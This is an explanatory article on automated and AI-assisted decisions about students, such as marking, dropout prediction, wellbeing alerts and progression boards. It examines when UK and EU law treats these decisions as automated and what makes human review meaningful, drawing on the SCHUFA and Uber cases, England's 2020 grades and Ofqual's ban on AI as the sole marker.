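# Automated decisions about students and the requirement of human review

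## Decisions about students and where AI enters them

Schools, universities and exam boards use software, increasingly AI, to mark work, predict who will fail or leave, flag suspected cheating and raise alerts about students' wellbeing. Laws, regulators and the institutions themselves often require human review, in which a person who can change the outcome examines what the software produced, either before it takes effect or after the student objects. How much this protects students depends on who the reviewer is, what they are shown and how much time they have for each case. The review also matters legally because some laws treat a decision as automated unless a person had a meaningful part in it.

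### Marks, progression and wellbeing

The University of the Basque Country's *AI and high-risk uses*, a guide to the European Union's AI Act, lists the decisions that call for particular care: admission, grading, the allocation of levels and pathways, study support, discipline and the monitoring of exams. Apart from admission, most of these decisions concern either assessment or progression. Schools have added a third kind of decision, about wellbeing.

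Assessment decisions determine the mark a piece of work receives. An eighteen-year-old in England whose university offer requires an A in chemistry could lose her place if her paper is one mark below the boundary. That mark might depend on whether a misspelt word counts as the right answer. Decisions about suspected cheating are also assessment decisions, because an institution that finds against a student often cancels or reduces the mark.

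Progression decisions determine whether a student passes, moves to the next stage, repeats, enters a higher or lower level, has to leave, or graduates. A nursing student who has failed a second-year module may go before a board that can let her resit, make her repeat the year or withdraw her from the course. If the board withdraws her, she loses the career she was training for and the fees she has paid, and a student from abroad may lose the right to stay in the country.

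Wellbeing decisions are less formal and often much faster. A fifteen-year-old types a line about wanting to die into a document on a school laptop at eleven at night. Monitoring software sends an alert, and someone at the school has to decide whether to ring his parents, ask a counsellor to see him, call the police or do nothing. He may be in danger, or he may be writing song lyrics. Ignoring a real crisis could cause irreversible harm, but a wrong or clumsy response also does damage. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, lists the common harms of monitoring: students get into trouble, are contacted by the police, or have their sexuality or gender identity revealed without their consent.

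### From data to appeal

Suppose a first-year engineering student attends a university with an early-warning system. The university holds his school grades, his attendance and a log of his visits to the online course site. People have already shaped these data, since somebody decided to treat logins as a sign of effort and lecturers record attendance. The student downloads everything on Mondays and works offline, and one lecturer forgot to record him at three lab sessions, so his records make him look increasingly disengaged. A person could correct this, but nobody has a reason to check his records yet.

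The software computes a score from the data, such as a 0.7 probability that the student will fail the year. If the score passes a threshold, it becomes a flag, a signal that a student or a piece of work needs attention. A person chose that threshold, probably once and for every student. People rarely look at individual scores at this step.

The system then recommends that he take the standard mathematics module next year rather than the advanced one. In *The student journey and AI*, an opinion piece for the London School of Innovation, Kathrani (2026) worries that steering students away from "stretch" modules because a model predicts they will struggle might improve retention in the short term but narrow what they can do later. An adviser, whom most people would picture as the human reviewer, reads the recommendation. She can talk to the student, discover the missing lab sessions and override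 the recommendation, or, with forty more cases waiting, she can just click "accept".

Officially, the adviser then makes the decision, and the student is placed on the standard module. Kathrani argues that a recommendation starts to work like a decision once staff act on it at scale, and the University of the Basque Country counts automatic acceptance and merely formal review as signs that the AI has decided in practice. This seems right, because if an adviser accepts two hundred recommendations without looking into any of them, her students would have had the same modules without her. But a high acceptance rate alone proves little, since an adviser who checks every case will also accept the good recommendations. People also tend to go along with a machine even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

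The student is then notified, often by an automatic email. If the email tells him his module but doesn't mention a prediction, he has no way of knowing that three lab sessions affected the decision. The last stage is the appeal, where a second person can review the case alongside the student's own account. He will appeal only if he knows there is something to object to, and by then term may have started.

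Exam marking follows a shorter version of this chain, from script to mark to grade. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, describes several ways to involve a person. A person may check none of the machine's marks, a sample of them, only those for scripts that the software has difficulty marking, or all of them. A human marker may also work in parallel, with large differences referred to a further examiner. Williamson points out that a human examiner's mark is usually not checked unless the exam board samples that script for quality control or somebody queries the result. Machine marking with review should therefore be compared with one examiner working alone to a deadline.

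### Fixed rules, predictors and language models

"The software" in these examples could be any of three rather different things, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest and simplest kind of automated decision applies a fixed rule. A program that fails everyone below 40% applies a pass mark that a person set. Programs can also mark answers this way. Williamson gives the example of a question whose only right answer is "oxygen", where the program awards one mark to everyone who wrote the word and none to everyone else. An examiner still has to use judgement in setting the rule, such as deciding which misspellings to accept and whether to allow the chemical symbol. Ofqual does not class this as AI, because human experts set the marking rules in full and the program cannot go beyond them. A bad rule can still do a lot of harm, but anyone who can read it can see why a student got the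 result.

A predictor gets its rule from past cases. Its developers give it thousands of essays marked by people, or the records and outcomes of thousands of former students, and a training procedure finds the combination of features that best reproduces those marks or outcomes. A simple model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability or a mark. Specialists can follow that arithmetic, but not the many layers of calculation in a deep neural network. With either kind of model, Williamson notes, the same answer always gets the same mark. But the predictor also reproduces the patterns in the old marks, including any prejudices, and it may use features that have no bearing on quality. The standard example is the length of an essay, which can bring the machine's marks closer to those of human markers. A prediction of failure is based on how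 students with similar records fared, so the engineering student's 0.7 is as much about them as about him.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of general text and can then follow written instructions. An exam board can train one further on marked answers, which makes it a kind of predictor, or it can skip that step and simply give the model a mark scheme and an answer and ask for a mark. Skipping the training suits exams because boards rarely reuse a question and so have few old answers to train on. However, the same answer may get different marks on different runs, and nobody can say with confidence how the model reached any of them. The model's stated confidence may also not match how often it is right. Language models can also summarise a student's file for a progression board. This can still affect the decision, because if the summary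 leaves out a bereavement, board members who read only the summary will not take it into account.

The reviewer's job depends on the kind of system that produced the decision. If it applied a fixed rule, she can check the rule. If it made a prediction, she needs to find out whether the data are right and whether this student differs from earlier ones in some way the data miss. If a language model gave the mark, she can do little except read the work.

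### Errors, base rates and agreement

A system can flag a case that does not warrant a flag (a false positive) or fail to flag one that does (a false negative). The number of each error depends on the quality of the system and on the base rate, which is the share of cases that do warrant one. The table below shows the results of one invented system on two invented courses with 1,000 students each. On both courses, the system flags 80% of the students who would fail and wrongly flags 10% of those who would pass.

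| Course | Would fail, flagged | Would fail, not flagged (false negatives) | Would pass, flagged (false positives) | Would pass, not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 10% would fail | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| B: 2% would fail | 16 | 4 | 98 | 882 |

The system raises 170 flags on course A, and 80 of them (47%) are right. The same system raises 114 flags on course B, and only 16 (14%) are right, so an adviser there who accepts every flag will be wrong roughly six times in seven. A higher threshold would spare some of the 98 students wrongly flagged on course B, but it would also miss more of the students who go on to fail. Whether to raise it depends on what a flag leads to, since an unfounded accusation of cheating does far more harm than an unnecessary offer of extra tutoring. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot catch the false negatives.

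Marking needs a different measure, because often no correct answer exists to check against. Accuracy makes sense when the answer is "oxygen", but several marks may be defensible for an essay, and Williamson considers it more appropriate to measure a marker's agreement with a senior examiner. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which the same table can illustrate if "would fail" now means that a human examiner failed the script and "flagged" means that the software failed it. On course A the two agree on 80 fails and 810 passes, or 89% of scripts. On course B they agree on 90%.

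These figures make the software look better than it is. Nearly everyone passes, so two markers who assigned passes and fails at random, in the same proportions, would still agree on 76% of scripts on course A and 87% on course B. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is 0.53 on course A and 0.21 on course B. A program that passed everybody on course B would agree with the examiner 98% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

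Published rates of agreement between essay-marking programs and human readers depend on what counts as agreement. *Computer Analysis of Essay Content for Automated Score Prediction* (Burstein, Braden-Harder and colleagues, 1998) tested an early program and reported 95% "exact or adjacent" agreement with human readers on one set of essays. If the reader gave an essay a 4, a program score of 3, 4 or 5 counted as agreement. That measure may be adequate for comparing systems, but a student who needed the 4 could receive a 3 and the result would still count as agreement.

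A disagreement between a person and a machine means something different from one between two people. Two examiners differ mostly because of individual quirks, but software may also differ from examiners in a consistent direction, for example by marking down one group of students. Williamson reports a consensus in testing guidance that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that automated marks are valid.

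### From essay scoring to chatbots

Automated marking predates the current interest in AI. In 1999 the GMAT, the entrance test for business schools, became the first large-scale assessment to use automated essay scoring, according to *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005), a report by the test's owner. The change was controversial. The program, e-rater, came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. It counted features such as clauses of various types, modal verbs like "would" and "could", and words that signal cause or contrast, and calculated how often they occurred per sentence and per essay, according to *Robo-Grader*, a textbook chapter from Open Oregon.

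Human review came in early. A research note from ETS recommended that human readers score essays alongside the e-rater program, as a compromise that would reduce the need for expensive readings and ease critics' concerns. According to ETS, high-stakes tests such as the GRE for graduate school and the TOEFL test of English still combine e-rater with human ratings. Low-stakes practice tests also use the program.

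Automated marking once needed a testing company with a stock of marked essays, but after ChatGPT's release in 2022 any teacher could paste in an essay and a mark scheme. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 34% of American teachers used AI tools in their classrooms in 2023, 61% in 2025, and 62% in a survey of 590 teachers between August and October 2026. Those figures cover every kind of use, including lesson planning. AI has entered the marking of high-stakes exams more slowly. In England, Ofqual's rules still do not allow AI to be the sole marker, whose mark stands without another judgement.

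The best recent figures on the uses that directly concern students come from a survey by Laird and colleagues of 806 American public school teachers of grades 6 to 12, which asked about the 2024–25 school year. Of these teachers, 45% used AI grading tools, 61% said their school used student data to predict things like dropping out or readiness for college, 89% said it monitored students' online activity, and 20% said the school or district tried to predict which students would commit a crime or an act of violence. Teachers may not know what the district office runs. The question about dropping out also did not mention AI, so some of the 61% may be describing a fixed rule in a spreadsheet.

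International figures are lower and a little older. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, which draws on a 2024 survey of teachers, found that about one in three had used AI in their work, and that a quarter of those had used it to review data on students' participation or performance. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*, the global teachers' union federation's summary of the same survey, reports that 26% of users had assessed or marked work with it. That means roughly one teacher in twelve used AI to assess or mark work in 2024. The OECD thinks uptake has probably grown since.

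Evidence on how universities use AI in decisions about students is limited. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* reports on a 2026 survey by the Digital Education Council with more than 45,000 responses from students and staff in 35 countries, but the 77% counts faculty who use AI in teaching for any purpose. *AI in assessment* (2026), the software company Watermark's summary of a report it sponsored, cites an analysis of 74,000 conversations that people in higher education had with the chatbot Claude, only 7% of which involved assessing students. That analysis would miss other chatbots and any prediction or proctoring system that a university runs centrally.

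## When a decision counts as automated

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra rights over automated decisions. A decision counts as automated only if it is about a person, is based solely on automated processing, and has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. A student whose case doesn't meet all three conditions doesn't get these rights, however much the software contributed. The rest of data protection law still requires accurate data and fair treatment, but it gives her no general right to have a person review her case.

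### Article 22 and its British replacement

The test comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. Article 22 allows an organisation to make a significant decision by solely automated means only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

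Contract and consent are both weak grounds for automating decisions about students. A university whose staff could make the decision themselves will struggle to show that automation is necessary, and a student who needs the degree can hardly refuse consent, so legislation is the remaining ground. Schools face a further obstacle because, under Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, solely automated decisions of this kind "should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding as articles are, so this is not a ban. Still, a school that used an algorithm alone to fail a fourteen-year-old would have to explain why the recital did not rule that out.

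Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the change into force on 5 February 2026. The old safeguards still apply to automated decisions made before that date. Inside Privacy reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British university that has a lawful basis for using the data may now let software make a significant decision about a student by itself. The university must tell her about the decision, let her make representations, have a person intervene if she asks, and let her contest the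 result. The EU has not loosened its rules in this way, as the law firm Dechert noted in *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026).

In the EU, whether a decision counts as automated largely determines whether the institution may make it that way, while in the UK it usually determines only whether the student has the four safeguards. This gives a British institution a reason to claim that a person was involved, because it owes the student none of the safeguards if the claim holds up. Universities have the same choice that Chambers and Partners describes for employers. They can admit that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards, or they can make sure the human involvement is real.

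The UK kept a stricter rule for "special category" data, which covers health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Under Article 22B, an institution may not take a significant decision by solely automated means if the decision relies even partly on such data, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Suppose the early-warning system that flagged the engineering student had also counted his visits to the university's counselling service. If the software then placed him on a module with no meaningful human involvement,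 and this affected him significantly, the university would have to meet one of these conditions, even if the visits had changed his score only slightly.

New regulations or guidance could still change how the UK test works. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare particular kinds of human involvement meaningful or not, and particular effects significant or not. A minister could in principle declare that a board's approval of a list of results is enough. The ICO's interpretation is also provisional. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and its *Technology* page schedules the final version for winter 2026. In mid-November, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the work as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's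 *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### Decisions and significant effects

Neither version of the law defines a decision. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. It excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set. For example, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the till carries it out. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a judgement about a person when it uses their rental history and behaviour to determine whether to let them a property. A program that fails every student who scores below 40% seems only to apply a set rule, whereas a model that uses logins to predict who will fail seems to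 make a judgement about each student.

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A legal effect changes someone's legal status or rights, as a fine or the refusal of a licence does. To judge whether an effect is similarly significant, the ICO tells organisations to consider its impact on access to education, among other things, and gives "awarding grades" and "personalised learning" as examples. Not every mark is a significant decision, however. A difference of one mark might change nothing for a student in the middle of a grade, but a student who needs an A for a university place could lose the place over it.

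The exam board usually can't tell these two students apart in advance. The ICO says an organisation that can't confidently tell which people its decisions affect significantly should give the safeguards to everyone. It also warns that a decision with little impact on most people could be significant for a child.

Module placement is less clear. A student placed in standard rather than advanced mathematics for a year may be barely affected, unless the degree he wants requires the advanced module. An automatic offer of extra tutoring would normally fall below the threshold, much as the ICO thinks a streaming service's film recommendations do.

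### When a score is itself the decision

The engineering student's early-warning system produced only a score and a recommendation. An institution could argue that an adviser always makes the decision in such a system. The CJEU considered a similar argument in the SCHUFA case.

A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU worried that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it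 because it didn't know how the scoring worked.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. As the National Law Review reports, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The most important fact seems to have been that the banks' staff followed the score, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that a low one led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The scoring company therefore takes the automated decision and must inform the person, as the Swiss banking law site CDBF explains in *The credit scoring company must inform the persons concerned*.

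Suppose a university buys a dropout-risk score from an education vendor and refuses to re-enrol nearly every student who scores above 0.8. This closely resembles SCHUFA, because the university is ending a contract based on another organisation's score. If its advisers instead treat the score as one piece of evidence and often depart from it, the ruling probably doesn't apply. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Advisers may follow the score in most cases, but that alone proves little. It would be more informative to look at cases where the score conflicted with the rest of the student's file.

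The ruling may not apply to every school. The case concerned contracts, and a state school that moves a pupil to a lower set on the basis of a bought-in score isn't ending a contract. A court would have to extend the reasoning to cover that decision, and it might well do so because the gap in protection would be just as wide for the pupil.

Who owes the student an explanation depends on the vendor's role. SCHUFA scored people for its own purposes and sold the results. An education vendor often only runs software on a university's records under the university's instructions, and data protection law then treats the university as the responsible party (the "controller"). The university itself must then be able to explain the score, and it should settle this with the vendor before signing the contract. A vendor that pools records from many institutions and decides for itself what to predict looks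 more like SCHUFA, and a student might have a direct claim against it.

British courts can take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. The ICO's position has similar consequences for institutions. The introduction to its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), addresses organisations that use a vendor's tools as well as those that build their own, so a British university can't leave the question to its vendor.

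### What makes human involvement meaningful

Most disputes about students are likely to be about whether a decision was "solely" automated, since there is nearly always a person somewhere in the process. Article 22A of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, including predictions. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so a reviewer may find it difficult to explain or challenge the result.

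The ICO expects the reviewer to have the authority and discretion to change the decision, and the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The reviewer should consider the data and factors behind the decision, and do so before the institution applies it to the student. A review after an appeal is a safeguard, but the original decision still counts as automated. The ICO does not specify how long a review should take, but thirty seconds is unlikely to be enough.

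Designing the system does not count as human involvement in a decision, because the designers finish before the system reaches any particular student. Entering the data does not count either. Spot checks are not enough, since the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. If an exam board's examiners check a sample of machine-marked scripts, as in one of the arrangements that Williamson describes, the ICO would still regard the marks on the other scripts as solely automated. The legal test applies separately to the decision about each student, even if the board has good evidence that the marks are accurate on average.

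In three linked judgments of April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company's human reviews were real. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached those decisions, but their right to an explanation of the logic depended on whether the decisions were automated. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

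The court didn't accept that this was enough. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers in London, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court's finding on this point. The result still depended on the evidence for each driver. The law firm BDK Advokati reports in *Uber judgment* that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' information requests, but that the fourth driver had not shown enough.

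The other two judgments concerned more routine decisions. Besides deactivation, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" among the decisions that met the test. Ola calculated the fraud scores, which closely resemble a cheating score for students. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola case, a company must make sure its oversight of such decisions is more than token.

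The most useful lesson for universities is probably that they need evidence that human review affects decisions. Uber named a team and described what it did, but lost because it couldn't show that the team's work had made a difference. A university that says its advisers review every recommendation should expect to have to produce some cases in which an adviser spoke to the student or changed the outcome. The ICO likewise tells organisations to record how the human was involved. Many may not be able to, since the ICO's draft impact assessment from May 2026 refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

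### A machine-marked multiple-choice test

A first-year student scores 38% on a multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 40%, and the software records a fail. Nobody has looked at her answers, so the process is solely automated. If the fail means she must repeat the year, the effect is also significant. Whether this counts as an automated decision then depends on whether the software made a decision at all. On the ICO's reading it probably didn't, because her lecturers set the correct answers and the pass mark, and the software only applied them.

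This is sensible in most cases, since having a person recount correct boxes would achieve little. But the ICO's distinction is less clear than its payment-card example suggests. In another example, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO classes this as a decision with meaningful human involvement. If applying a fixed rule were never a decision, the ICO would not have needed to rely on the manager's review to conclude that the warning wasn't solely automated.

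In the EU the student has a slightly better argument. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that it also covers processing without profiling, and it contains no exception for fixed rules. But Recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and counting correct answers may not amount to that. The argument would be stronger in both places if the test were adaptive, with a statistical model choosing the questions and estimating the student's ability from the pattern of her answers.

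### Attendance letters at Greenwich

The University of Greenwich's *Automated decision making and profiling* is a public list of the university's automated processes. When a student's attendance is unacceptable, a system automatically sends a letter warning that the university will withdraw the student unless they make contact. The student can then explain the absence, and any final withdrawal is manual.

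The letter is automated, but by itself it doesn't change his enrolment, so it probably lacks the significant effect the test requires. The withdrawal clearly has such an effect, so whether it counts as automated depends on whether the manual step is meaningful. If a member of staff looks into why the student has been absent and is free to keep him on the course, a person has taken the decision. If she simply withdraws everyone on a list of those who didn't reply, her role is hard to distinguish from that of the team in Kraków.

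Greenwich describes a second process for students who don't complete their registration. The system changes a code on the student's record to show that he has withdrawn, but the university completes the process only after warning him and giving him a chance to say he intends to return. That chance to reply is a valuable protection, but it isn't human involvement. A student whose warning went to his junk folder could lose his place without anyone considering his case. The university's best legal argument would be that it is applying a fixed rule.

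The list also covers learning analytics, the use of data on attendance and participation to spot students who need help. Greenwich explains that any intervention is human and is for the student's benefit. Only the first reason is relevant to the legal test. When Parliament rewrote the equivalent rules for law enforcement in the same *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, it limited them to "adverse" effects. Article 22A has no such limit, so a decision that helps a student can still count.

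### Assessment boards at Sunderland

At most British universities, a board of academics meets after the exams to confirm who passes, progresses or graduates. The University of Sunderland has automated much of this work. *Automating Decisions and University Boards*, a set of slides by Wake, the university's head of assessment, regulations and progression, divides the decisions into automated and discretionary ones. Sunderland first tried this in 2024 with three boards that covered more than 3,000 students and considered fewer than 1,000 profiles. In the trial year that followed, 14 central boards covered 14,000 students and considered 472 profiles, or about 3%.

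The university cancelled 70 ordinary boards as a result. The new boards took 20 minutes, compared with an average of an hour and a half, and staff processed results in under two working days instead of five. Wake also lists more consistent decisions as a success.

Apparently no human individually reviewed the other 97% of students, and whether a student progresses is plainly significant. As with the multiple-choice test, the main question is whether the system made a decision. If it applied the university's regulations, for example by letting everyone who had passed every module move up, the academics who wrote the regulations had already decided. This is easy to accept for a student who passed everything. It would be more troubling if the system also withdrew students automatically, because a rule about failed credits can't take account of a bereavement unless somebody has entered it in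 the system. Wake does not list which outcomes Sunderland automated.

The old boards did not necessarily give every student a careful review. At an hour and a half each, the 70 cancelled boards would have had about 27 seconds per student if they had covered the same 14,000 students. The new boards had about 36 seconds for each of the 472 profiles. Members may have studied the papers beforehand in both cases, but on these figures the old system would have had as much difficulty meeting the ICO's criteria as the new one.

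Sunderland plans to use models of student profiles to inform the thresholds in its regulations. People would still set the rules. But if the university used such a model to predict how an individual student would do, and let the prediction determine whether she progressed, it would be making an automated decision in the ICO's sense.

### England's 2020 exam grades

The best-known dispute about automated grading was over a statistical model rather than AI in the modern sense. The government cancelled England's summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved in each subject and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual was concerned that teachers' grades would be too generous overall, so it designed the model to standardise them.

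For a large group, the model started with the grades the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject. It then adjusted them for the difference between those students' results and this year's group's results in GCSEs, the exams taken at sixteen. Suppose a school had 30 A-level chemistry students, and 20% of its earlier students had got an A or better. If GCSE results predicted 22% for the earlier students and 25% for this year's, the model added the 3-point difference to the 20%, giving 23%, or about seven students. Grades were then given out in rank order, so leaving aside some later national adjustments, the student ranked eighth would get a B even if her teachers had submitted an A. For very small groups the model used the teachers' grades instead, and for somewhat larger ones it combined the teachers' grades with the statistical method.

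On results day, 13 August 2020, about 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than the ones teachers had submitted, most of them by one grade. A student backed by the campaign group Foxglove threatened legal action, partly on the ground that the grading was unlawful automated decision-making under Article 22, which then applied in the UK. Ofqual said the grades were not automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff had been involved. The ICO noted Ofqual's position and told worried students to approach the exam boards first. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades and gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, and no court ever ruled on whether the calculated grades were automated decisions.

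These grades were clearly significant, and the model did much more than apply a pass mark, so the dispute was over whether the decisions were "solely" automated. Ofqual had a reasonable argument that they were not, because the teachers' rankings were human judgements about individual students and determined their order. But in large groups the teachers had no say in where the model set the boundary between an A and a B, and they could not change a grade once they had seen it. The teachers had supplied data and Ofqual had designed a system, and neither counts as meaningful involvement under the criteria in the ICO's current draft. The answer would be different for a student in a very small group, who received her teachers' grade.

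If the grades were decided solely by automated means, the exam boards needed one of Article 22's exceptions, most plausibly authorisation by law. Under the UK's present rules they would not need an exception for ordinary data, but they would have to let each student contest her grade and obtain human intervention. In 2020 they would have had to offer human intervention for every calculated grade, including about 280,000 A-level grades that the model had lowered.

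## What laws, regulators and institutions require

Data protection law covers automated decisions of every kind, from loans to exam grades. Other rules deal specifically with AI or education, and some call for human involvement even when the decision would not count as solely automated. A few ban particular uses of AI. Others let AI assist a person who makes the decision, or let it produce a result that a person must confirm. The weakest provide human review only if the student asks for it.

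Outright bans are rare. The EU's AI Act prohibits most systems that infer students' emotions, and New York City's public schools limit the use of AI in grading, discipline and special education plans. Bans on AI acting alone are more common, such as Ofqual's for exam marking in England.

### Why AI may not be the sole marker in England

In September 2023 Ofqual told all the awarding organisations it regulates, which include the exam boards, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. The rules cover GCSEs, A-levels and many vocational qualifications, but not university degrees. Ofqual (2024) explained that they require human judgement in marking decisions. It was also worried that AI marks could be biased, inaccurate and hard to explain. It was cautious because results affect which courses and jobs people can go on to, and because awarding organisations in England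 issue about 11 million certificates a year.

The requirement for human judgement rests on how Ofqual defines an assessor. Ofqual's *Section J*, the part of its binding conditions that defines their terms, describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using set criteria to judge the level a student has reached. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from one awarding organisation to its schools and colleges, concludes that an assessor must therefore be a person who can make judgements, which rules out marking by AI alone.

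The definition doesn't settle whether an assessor must be human, because "person" in the same document includes companies and other bodies unless the context suggests otherwise. An exam board could argue that the board itself is the assessor and the software is its tool. This argument would probably fail, because a company can hardly judge an essay except through somebody who reads it. Elsewhere Ofqual refers to inconsistent marking by "human Assessors", which might mean that all assessors are human or might imply that some are not.

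Ofqual's ban does not extend to programs that only apply rules set by human experts, although the definition, read literally, would also forbid a computer to mark a multiple-choice test. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, made the same distinction in a speech in July 2026. According to Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, he warned that AI can "extend beyond the rules initially set by humans", particularly in cases that nobody anticipated. The ICO makes a similar distinction between applying a rule and making a decision.

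Ofqual's policy reasons probably matter more than the definition, because Ofqual writes its own conditions and could change them. According to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*, Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that AI still makes mistakes and that its marks are hard to challenge. The same month, Ofqual (2026) described AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Better technology could resolve those objections.

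Ofqual's chief regulator argued in Tes, an education magazine, that students who sit GCSEs and A-levels enter into an implied social contract. They take standardised tests and in return get results that employers and universities value. On this view, the contract holds only if the public trusts the marking. If people would not trust a machine's marks even when they were accurate, Ofqual would have a reason to keep the rule on human review.

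Ofqual is slightly less strict about using AI to supervise exams than to mark them. In December 2023 it told awarding organisations that using AI as the only remote invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant", whereas it had said that using AI as the sole marker does not comply. The definition of invigilation also refers to supervision by "an appropriate person".

### What the July 2026 update changed

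On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper. The new paper keeps the same five objectives (fairness for students, valid qualifications, security, public confidence and innovation) but changes the emphasis. The 2024 introduction focused on new considerations raised by generative AI, including risks to coursework, while the new one focuses on efficiency, productivity and growth. The business secretary has also joined the education and technology secretaries in requesting the paper.

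The sole-marker rule has not changed. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British association of teachers of deaf children, includes the assurance that "our regulatory approach remains the same". Ofqual repeated the rule in November 2026. The position on invigilation also seems unchanged. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, an article by an exam software company, concludes that supervision by AI alone still appears incompatible with Ofqual's requirements. RM sells AI invigilation and is adding AI marking to its platform, so it has little reason to exaggerate the restriction. The article also notes that some other countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual would allow.

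Bauckham wants Parliament to go further. In his July speech he said that "we must legislate and regulate" to make clear what AI may do and "what it absolutely cannot".

### Teachers who mark with a chatbot

A ban on AI as the *sole* marker doesn't specify how much of the marking a person has to do. This became a public dispute in November 2026, over coursework that teachers mark themselves. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that advice from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, lets teachers use tools such as ChatGPT to help mark it. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called the advice preposterous. He said there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark fairly or accurately, that teachers had received no training in using them for this, and that nothing restricted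 which ones they could use. He also pointed out that the education secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament she didn't believe AI had a place in marking students' work.

JCQ has said that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking and that expert human oversight must remain. This limited permission to use AI in marking was not entirely new. Haileybury Turnford's *JCQ updated AI rules and guidance May 2025* (2025), a summary that a Hertfordshire school put online, already told schools to ensure that teachers "do not rely solely on AI tools" for marking. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from a vocational awarding organisation, helps teachers use AI in marking that counts towards a qualification, partly to reduce their workload.

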